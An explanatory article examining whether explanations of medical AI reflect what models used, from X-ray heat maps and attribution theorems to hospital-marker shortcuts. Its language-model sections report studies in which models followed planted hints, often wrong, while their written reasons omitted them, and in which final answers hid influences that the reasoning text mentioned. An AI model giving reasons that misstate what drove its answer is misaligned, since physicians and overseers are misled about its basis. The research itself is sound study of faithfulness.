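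Grad-CAM makes a heat map from the internal values of an image classifier. The network turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids, each recording where some visual pattern occurred. In the last layer that produces such grids, they are coarse, perhaps 7 by 7 cells for the whole chest. The program computes the gradient, which is how fast the "pneumonia" score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It weights the grids by their gradients, adds them up, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the X-ray. The physician sees a smooth patch of colour where patterns favouring pneumonia occurred, but the map doesn't show evidence against pneumonia.

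### Scrambling the model

A heat map that depends on what a model has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images (theirs reached over 95% accuracy on them), but it does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

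Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced practically the same map however much of the network was random, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, so its output would look reassuring because it followed the anatomy.

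Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. Its pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original map almost as soon as the scrambling began. But in the map for a picture of a bird, the bird was still visible after several rounds of scrambling, and a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a genuine one.

The failures now look less conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, a map may highlight that object whatever the network has learned. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no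 reason to prefer either method.

The weight-scrambling test can expose a heat map that has nothing to do with the model, but a map that changes completely when the weights are scrambled can still highlight regions the model didn't use. Developers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new type of image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Other common measures of quality can also miss problems. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed the scrambling test had done very well on them.

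### The same scores from different models

The two fever models had identical SHAP scores but responded differently when the fever went away. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any method that is both complete and linear has this problem. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate feature effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

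Say a physician wants to know whether a watermark on the X-ray affects the predicted probability of disease, and she has some rule for deciding this from the watermark's score. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and its specificity is its chance of correctly finding none. Someone who ignores the score and answers "yes" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. Guessing always gives a total of 100%. The theorem is that no rule based on the score can be sure of beating this. In the worst case over the possible models,

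specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof relies on the fact that a feature's score depends partly on the model's output for reference cases, which may be very unlike this patient. Altering the model for those distant cases can give the feature any score without changing how the model behaves near the patient. The watermark can therefore score zero whether the model ignores it or relies on it.

Neural networks are flexible enough for this construction, but training might rarely produce such models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets (five of tables, three of images) and checked whether the scores predicted what happened when they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method did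 about as well as guessing on images.

The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps than it seems, because each "feature" was a single pixel and a physician cares about regions. Grad-CAM wasn't in the experiments, and its values don't sum the way the theorem requires, so its accuracy is still unknown.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and answering it by changing the input and running the model again. They assume a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and ask whether a shift of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs. For ten pixels of a watermark considered together, exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a developer but not for a physician working by hand during a consultation.

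### Correlated findings and missing tests

Some features rise and fall together, such as two measures of blood pressure, and a model can use either one in place of the other. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and the next run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of such features can't be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and have no ties all at once. If two good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the features as tied. They checked the proof by computer. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

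Hospital data show similar disagreement. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, studied models that predict which patients on a ward will deteriorate within eight hours. Across their models, explanation methods and training runs, the top-scored feature was the same for 84% of patients, but the top three were the same for fewer than 3%. Some of this disagreement may be real, since different models can use different features. Vital signs are also closely related, so two lists that name different ones may describe the same decline.

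Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties, which brought reversals below 1%. But the average describes a group of models, and only one model classified this patient. A ranking taken from that model alone could be perfectly faithful to it. The theorem limits the conclusions the physician may draw beyond that model, such as that blood pressure matters more than pulse in this disease, or that the next version of the software will weigh them the same way.

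Missing test results cause a different problem, because the software has to fill the gap with something. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied models that predicted which of 307 patients with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Every patient had a full set of test results. Kamalov hid some of them, filled the gaps in five common ways, and used exact Shapley values to divide credit for the predictions among the tests. Between 12% and 23% of the credit went to tests whose results the model had never received. When four kinds of test were hidden, the share was 28% to 45%.

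The credit each test received also depended on the choice of reference. When the software filled the gaps with average values, the missing tests got no credit if the reference was an average patient and 18% if it was a sample of real patients, although the model and the patient were the same.

Kamalov treats any credit for a missing test as unfaithful. It may be fairer to call the scores accurate about the model but misleading about the patient. The model received a number in place of the brain scan, and that number influenced its output, but a physician could misread "amyloid scan: raises risk" as a finding about someone who never had the scan.

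### Comparing explanations with the disease

The best-known medical evaluations compare heat maps with radiologists' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heat map methods against two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, partly by counting how often the hottest point fell inside the outline. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human standard.

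Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists overall. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred in several places. The classifier detected devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, yet the heat map's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Pneumonia wasn't among the ten findings because it is a clinical diagnosis, which a radiologist can't simply outline.

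Harvard Medical School announced these results under the headline *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The headline is fair if physicians want heat maps to locate disease, but less clearly fair if they want them to show what the model used, since Saporta and colleagues concede that a miss could come from either the model or the map.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) presents a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker, every X-ray without one has an "L", and the model relies entirely on the letters. An explanation method that always highlights the letter will never highlight a fracture, but one that highlights bones at random sometimes will. A comparison with radiologists' markings would therefore favour the random method, even though the other method correctly shows what the model used.

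A milder version of this problem can occur with an enlarged heart. Radiologists outline the whole heart, but a model may need only its edges. The point chosen by radiologists fell inside the outline 97% of the time, compared with 38% for Grad-CAM's point. Some of that difference may arise because radiologists and the model recognise a large heart in different but reasonable ways. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* measures how much of a map lies within the lungs, which has the same limitation.

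Feature scores raise a similar problem. When a ward patient deteriorated, the hospital's system recorded which measurement had set off the alarm, and Brankovic and colleagues checked whether it matched the top-scored feature. Among correct predictions, the two matched for 48% of patients with one model and SHAP, and for 69% with another. The figures rose to between 75% and 80% when they left out patients whose top feature was administrative, such as length of stay. But if a model did rely on length of stay, a list with that feature at the top was faithful, even though it was counted as a mismatch in the first figures.

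A more direct test of faithfulness keeps only the regions that a map rates highest and checks how much of the prediction remains. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* ran this test on chest X-rays. Regions chosen by Grad-CAM scored 0.594, worse than regions chosen at random (0.683), while the best method, a variant of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.735. The paper advises caution with this measure because it disagreed with how focused and explainable the maps looked. That is a weak reason, since a focused map can be wrong. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of the picture missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may handle it strangely. Ablation has the same weakness, especially when it removes large areas.

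Another check is to repeat the explanation under slightly different conditions. Lago and colleagues changed the X-ray dose and the angle of artificial mammograms, and the heat maps shifted noticeably although the model's accuracy stayed stable. The maps may still have been right, because a model can reach equally good answers from different parts of an image. But a physician who sees the colour move after a repeat scan can't tell whether the model or the map method caused the shift.

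### Where the model looked and what it saw

Even a heat map that passes all these tests shows only which region of the image the model used, not which feature in that region. This is the interpretability gap, and ablation doesn't close it. Covering the lower right lung hides the dense patch, the rib edges and any tube at once, so the predicted probability falls whichever of them the model was using. To find out which one it was, someone would have to change a single feature within the region, for instance by digitally removing the tube while leaving the patch.

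Lists of features have a similar gap, even though they name each feature. In the ward study, one of the strongest predictors was the number of vital signs that staff had recorded. That number, which isn't a symptom, probably reflects how closely the nurses were already watching the patient, but a physician has to work that out herself.

Holm suggests adding text that states which features of the highlighted area mattered, and notes that the right level of detail depends on the reader's purpose. Such text could help show what the model used, but only if it is faithful to the model. A sentence such as "dense patch in the lower right lung" is harder to test than a heat map because it makes a more specific claim.

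### Models that are readable by design

Some developers avoid attribution methods by building a model simple enough to display. An additive model gives each finding its own table or curve of points and adds the points up. The physician can read the whole table, which is how a puzzling link between asthma and a lower risk of death was found in one such model.

But a purely additive model can't represent an interaction. Most additive models add the contributions of findings on a scale where adding is equivalent to multiplying odds. If such a model matched the first three predictions in the fever example, it would predict 53% instead of 70% for a patient with both findings. The developer can add a separate entry for fever and age together, which makes the interaction visible to anyone.

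These tables describe the model exactly, but they don't show what causes the disease. Caraker and colleagues point out that Lasso, a common way of fitting simple models, can put all the weight on one of two correlated features, even though the other may matter just as much to the patient.

MedicalPatchNet applies the additive idea to chest X-rays. It cuts each image into 64 squares and uses the same network to score each square without information from the others. A positive score counts for the disease and a negative score against it. The model averages the scores and converts the average to a probability. For example, if four squares scored 6, −1, 0 and −1, the average would be 1 and the probability 73%. If the first square scored 0 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the probability 38%. The map therefore shows the scores the model used to calculate the probability, and the image affects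 the result only through those scores.

Wienholt and colleagues trained it on 223,414 X-rays and compared it with an ordinary classifier built from the same network. The two averaged 0.907 and 0.908 over ten findings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pneumonia was an exception, and larger squares worked noticeably better for it, perhaps because recognising it takes a wider view. The hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outlines 49% of the time, against 38% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary classifier and 81% for radiologists. The arithmetic is much better evidence of faithfulness than that improvement over Grad-CAM, which isn't evidence of it by the argument of their own thought experiment.

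The guarantee has limits, most of which they acknowledge. Each square spans an eighth of the image's width, several centimetres of chest, and the network that scores it is as opaque as any other, so the interpretability gap remains inside every square. A distortion that affects the whole image, such as one manufacturer's way of processing X-rays, shifts every square's score together and won't stand out on the map. The model also can't combine distant signs, such as an enlarged heart with shadows in both lungs. The smoother maps that the software offers are averages over many shifted copies of the X-ray, so they don't show the exact calculation behind this one label.

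In a concept-based model, one part scores concepts that physicians use, such as "dense patch" or "fluid around the lung", and another part classifies the patient from those scores alone. The physician can see which concepts counted, and she can often correct a score and watch the classification change. This makes the last step transparent, but an ordinary network still produces the concept scores from the image. If that network has learned to give a high "dense patch" score whenever there is a tube, the physician will see a relevant finding named when the network was responding to the tube.

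## Whether a language model's written reasons show what it used

A language model can describe a finding in words, such as "dense patch in the lower right lung." Given a patient's history, it will write a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons that reads like a colleague's note. These reasons tell the physician more than a heat map does if they faithfully report what the model used, but otherwise they mislead her more.

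The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces both the diagnosis and the reasons this way, and no step translates the calculation behind the diagnosis into English. The model has learned from text in which people who diagnose pneumonia mention fever and a dense patch, so it tends to mention them too.

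Reasons that a model writes after its diagnosis can't have influenced that diagnosis. When the model writes the reasons first, a format known as chain of thought, they can influence the diagnosis because the model computes it from text that includes them. But that text also includes the patient's history, and the diagnosis may depend on the history alone.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers. They had 14 models reason through medical exam questions, damaged the reasoning (for instance, by deleting a step or swapping a decisive word), and had each model continue from the damaged version. For 11 of the 14, accuracy changed by 1.6 percentage points or less. They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. Decorative reasoning may still accurately describe what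 did drive the answer, so it is not necessarily unfaithful.

Even "decorative" may be too strong, because Xu and colleagues left the question intact. A model that had relied on its reasoning the first time could work out the answer again from the question.

Researchers test for faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the output changes, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes. For written reasons, ablation means removing from the input a fact that the model cited, then asking again. If the answer stays the same, they count the fact as unused. In a hint test, they add a remark such as "the correct answer is B". If the answer changes to B and the reasons don't mention the remark, the reasons have left out something that affected the answer.

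### Three commercial models

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The makers of all three models have since released newer ones.

In the ablation test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. A program then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the model again. This method comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. In the hint test, the program added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

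| Model | Removing a cited fact changed the answer | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 85% | 0% |

In Afolabi and colleagues' own results, removing a step harmed answers more often than it improved them for all three models. They report the opposite, that removal improved answers more often, and take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT-5, removals made 5% of the correct answers wrong and 31% of the wrong answers correct. But the model had 92 correct answers and only 8 wrong ones, so about 4.6 answers became wrong and 2.5 became correct, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

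If removing a fact the model cited turns a wrong answer into a right one, the fact probably did influence the answer, as the model's written reasons implied. The correction therefore isn't evidence against those reasons.

### When either of two findings would do

The 10% figure is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a model would answer "pneumonia" if it saw either a dense patch or a high fever, and this patient has both. Removing the patch changes nothing, because the fever is enough. Removing the fever changes nothing, because the patch is enough. The test counts both as unused, although removing the two together would change the answer. (SHAP would give each finding half the credit.)

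The problem gets worse with more findings. If a model needs any three of five findings, removing any one of them won't change its answer, so a list of reasons that correctly names all five will score zero.

One question that Afolabi and colleagues print shows how easily this happens. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and large vacuoles full of microbes in his white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The model cited the infections, so the program blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections". The next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". The test could hardly have detected that the model used the infections, because the question still mentioned them.

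The test also detects only changes in which option the model chooses. A finding that raises the model's probability for the right answer from 60% to 95% may count as unused, because that answer is the most likely one either way.

Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that redundancy could explain part of the low score. They edited exam questions, for example by dropping a sentence, reversing a symptom or changing the patient's age, and two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither clinician saw a clear change in the correct answer. The edits and questions differed from those in the ablation test, and the clinicians often disagreed about which cases were ambiguous. But a careful physician who used every finding would probably also keep her answer after most single removals, and so get a low score.

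So redundancy could account for most of the low scores, but that doesn't show that the models used what they cited. The exam questions are public, and a model that had memorised the answers during training would produce the same results. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out more generally that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information in the remaining steps.

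But redundancy can't explain every failure. Xu and colleagues took a question about preventing acute mountain sickness and changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, kept writing about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. In 73% of cases across the 11 open models, the reasoning didn't reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. That figure overstates the problem, since many of the edits changed details, such as age, that the models may never have given as reasons.

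### Why correct answers might score lower

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar ablation test on 150 MedQA questions with six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, usually five, and a program removed them one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

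The share was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and then rationalise them in plausible clinical language.

Redundant findings would produce the same gap even if the model took no shortcut. Exam writers usually include several findings that point to the correct answer. If each finding counts as one vote for a diagnosis, the correct answer might win by 4 votes to 1, and losing one vote would not change the result. A wrong answer is more likely to win narrowly, say by 3 to 2, and losing any of its three votes would then produce a tie. A model that reported its votes with perfect accuracy would therefore still score lower on its correct answers.

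The results by difficulty fit this explanation. Removing a concept changed MiniMax's answer only 3.5% of the time on questions that most of the models got right, and 38% of the time on the hardest questions, though there were only 23 of those. But easy questions may be easy because they contain plenty of clues or because a shortcut works on them, so these results don't confirm the explanation.

Chance is another possible explanation. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Bolla and colleagues measured this variation separately by asking every question ten times. On average across the six models, about 88% of the runs gave the same answer, so two runs of an unchanged question would disagree at least 12% of the time. If the ablation runs used the same random setting, about half of the 23% would have appeared even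 if the program had removed nothing.

The scores were highest where the answers were least stable. On the questions that MedGemma answered least consistently, 90% of the concepts it cited passed the test, compared with 4% on the questions that MiniMax answered most consistently. It is unlikely that MedGemma's reasons were so much more faithful when it kept changing its answer. If models are less consistent on questions they get wrong, which seems likely, chance would also help produce the gap between correct and wrong answers.

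Redundancy among concepts lowers the score and chance changes in answers raise it, so the true share of cited concepts that mattered could be higher or lower than 23%. Afolabi and colleagues say that removing concepts one at a time gives a lower bound on causal influence, but this too holds only if few answers changed by chance.

A worked example raises one more doubt about the 23%. A model diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed "DiGeorge Syndrome" among its concepts. This concept passed the ablation test, but it was the model's own conclusion and doesn't appear in the baby's history as printed, so it is unclear what the program removed.

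Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues can distort their score. The gap in scores between correct and incorrect answers is therefore poor evidence that correct answers come with less faithful reasons. It also doesn't show whether faulty reasoning is a sign that the answer is wrong, which requires judging the reasoning itself.

### Measuring the effect of whole concepts

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a more careful version of ablation. It works in four steps:

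1. A second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's age, vital signs or medical history. The medical questions had about ten each.
2. It rewrites the question once for each concept, removing everything that states it and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times. A concept's effect is the difference between the two sets of answers.
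4. GPT-4o also reads the model's explanations and records how often they imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

effect = Σ p′(y) ln [p′(y) / p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability of answer y on the original question and p′(y) its probability on the rewritten one. The effect is zero if nothing changes. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" 90% of the time and "bronchitis" 10% of the time, and removing the fever makes this 60% and 40%. The effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. A test that looked only at the most common answer would have recorded no effect at all.

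On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These are older models, and the estimates are rough: Claude's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. All three scores are positive, so the concepts that the explanations cited tended to have larger effects than the ones they left out. A physician needs this comparison to learn anything from a citation. Neither Afolabi and colleagues nor Bolla and colleagues can provide it, because they removed only facts the models had cited.

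Repeating each question 50 times deals with most of the chance variation, and statistical pooling across questions reduces it further. Removing a whole concept also avoids the mistake of blanking out one mention and leaving another, provided the rewriting works. (When Matton and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten medical questions, they found errors in 10%.)

But the method still removes one concept at a time, so it shares the redundancy problem. One question describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who refuses hospital meals and insists that she is fat. A model can still infer the disorder from the rest of the question after the word "anorexic" is removed. Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect it is why some concepts that explanations often cited had small effects. They propose removing related concepts together. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, so testing every pair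 50 times would take 2,250 runs per question. A developer could do that for a sample of questions.

Replacing a fact can show that a model used it when removing the fact does not. In an example from outside medicine, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time when comparing a man and a woman for a nursing job. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the candidate now described as a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. For the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because it is hard to say how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the answer.

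Redundancy can explain why removing a concept has little effect even when the model used it, but not why removing one has a large effect. The findings that explanations left out influential concepts are therefore much stronger than the findings that they cited concepts with little effect. In one question, a confused man has a dangerously low body temperature, and his father had found the windows of his cold apartment open. Claude had to identify which of the man's drugs was to blame. Its explanations always cited the physical examination, although removing it had little effect (0.05), which redundancy could explain. But removing the cold apartment had by far the largest effect of any concept (1.32), and the explanations mentioned it only 16% of the time, so a physician reading them would usually not have learned that it mattered to the answer.

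### What hints reveal

Hint tests avoid the redundancy problem for the same reason. The program adds a sentence, and if the answer then changes, that sentence must have caused the change, except in a few cases where the answer changed by chance. In the tests by Afolabi and colleagues, the wrong hints cut ChatGPT-5's accuracy from 91% to 26%.

Following a hint can be reasonable, since someone who tells you the correct answer to an exam question usually knows it. The problem for a physician is that the model's written reasons often omit the hint. Claude mentioned incorrect hints about half the time, but followed them 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned them. When the hint was correct, Claude mentioned it in none of 100 cases. Some of these omissions may be due to the limit of two to four sentences of reasoning, and the researchers' keyword search could have missed subtle mentions.

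*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, and two open models on 8,627 medical questions with two kinds of misleading sentence: an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% after the bare assertion. The 49% can't be compared directly with ChatGPT-5's 74%, because the questions and the wording of the hints differed. Models that OpenAI has released since GPT-5.4 may behave differently.

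On a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4 didn't mention the bare assertion in 87% of its responses, and 61% of those responses gave the planted answer. So about 53% of all its responses to the assertion gave the planted answer without mentioning the assertion. Omitting the invented claim was far less worrying, because only 2% of the responses that didn't mention it gave the planted answer. But a physician who doesn't know what misleading material the model received can't tell which of these rates applies to the response she is reading.

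Many recent models write a long reasoning text before the response that the user sees. Linzmayer and Elhadad could read this text in the two open models, and it usually mentioned the misleading sentence even when the response didn't. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap in 12 reasoning models, where 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. These rates are approximate because they also come from keyword searches. So the response can omit reasons that appear in the reasoning text, and the response is usually what a physician reads. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning text.

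Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for answers swayed by something other than clinical evidence. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 78% of them from the larger open model's reasoning text, but at most 32% from any model's responses. They wrote its instructions using the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases.

A model's written reasoning can also omit something that influenced it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 reasoning texts in which the smaller open model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each text off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish. The more of the text they included, the more likely the planted answer became. The misleading sentence had therefore shaped the reasoning without appearing in it. These were selected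 cases from one small model, but they show that written reasoning can affect the answer.

Medical records contain hints of this kind. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from note to note until it reads like an established fact. A hint's effect also depends on its source. A bare assertion raised the share of GPT-5.4's answers that matched it by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, 53 when it had no particular source, and only 4 when it came from the patient.

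Suppose a referral letter gives a diagnosis of pneumonia, and the model gives the same diagnosis, citing the patient's cough and fever. The physician may think she has two opinions when the model has only repeated the letter. She can't tell from the model's reasons whether its diagnosis adds anything to the letter. To find out, she would have to run the model again without the letter.

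## Telling relevant determinants from irrelevant ones, and what this says about future cases

A faithful explanation shows the physician which determinants influenced the model's output, but she still has to decide whether they are relevant to the disease. Most determinants are harder to judge than a dense patch, which is relevant, or the letter "R", which is not.

### How she can judge

The physician can start by asking whether a mechanism links the feature to the disease. Pneumonia fills the air spaces of the lung with fluid, which blocks more X-rays than air does, so the disease should produce a dense patch. No such mechanism links pneumonia to a letter on the film.

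The physician can also check the direction of each determinant's effect. A determinant may be relevant to the disease and still push the output the wrong way, as when a sign of danger lowers the predicted risk. A list of feature scores shows the direction with a plus or a minus, but many heat maps don't show it.

Then she can ask whether the link would hold in another hospital. That depends on why the determinant and the disease occur together:

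- The disease produces the determinant, as pneumonia produces a dense patch. This should hold anywhere.
- The determinant makes the disease more likely, as old age does. This holds widely, though its strength varies.
- Staff respond to the disease, for example by putting a drain in the chest of a patient with a collapsed lung. This holds wherever staff do the same.
- The training data happened to combine them, because most of the sick patients came from a hospital with its own style of marker. This holds only in those data.

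Even a variable with a sensible name can mislead the physician. Pierce and colleagues cite the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, who holds that prediction succeeds only if the variables are "stable causal categories", and they show how often medicine fails to meet this requirement. A review of models that predict acute kidney injury found 44 definitions of the condition. "Patient weight" may be a measured weight, an estimate, or an ideal weight for someone of that age and sex. An explanation that lists "weight" first looks equally reasonable in two hospitals that record different kinds of weight.

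### The asthma rule

In the asthma case, a model got the direction of asthma's effect wrong. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research who worked on the project, recounts that neural networks were the most accurate method, but that a program that learned readable if-then rules from the data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Theunissen and Browning tell this as a story about a neural network, but by Caruana's account the pattern came to light through the rule-learning program. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method. A network trained on the same data could easily have learned the same pattern, and nobody could have seen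 it by inspecting the network.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It was as accurate as the best of the old networks, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and anyone could see the asthma pattern in it. It also contained similar, equally worrying patterns. Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) reports that a history of chest pain or heart disease lowered the predicted risk too.

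A physician who asked only about mechanism would have accepted asthma as relevant, since it is a disease of the airways. A test at another hospital would probably have missed the problem too. The pattern came from the extra care that asthmatics receive, so the model would have scored just as well at any hospital that gave the same care. Caruana considers the model good enough for a health insurer but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The case is a strong argument for inspection, because reading the model's table revealed a fault that measuring its accuracy on past patients could not.

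### The model that recognised hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new X-rays from both and on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays from the first two systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

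The reason was that pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, because recognising the hospital doesn't help within a single system.

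To check this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied how unevenly the cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are rough.)

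Comparing test results exposed this fault before heat maps were used. Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its heat maps highlighted the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. So the marker identifies the hospital, but heat maps from this second network can't show that the pneumonia model used it.

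### The Covid-19 audit

The developers of many early models for detecting Covid-19 took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, then trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other.

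DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, reports that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the Spanish one. The models lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, which counts against the innocent explanation that the published X-rays showed unusually obvious disease.

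They then used three tools to find out what the models relied on:

1. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm.
2. An image generator learned to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.
3. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of Covid-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive one it stayed above 98%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, and a random sample of other X-rays confirmed the result.

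The swap is the most convincing evidence because it changed the suspected determinant without changing the lungs. The heat maps were useful mainly for suggesting what to swap.

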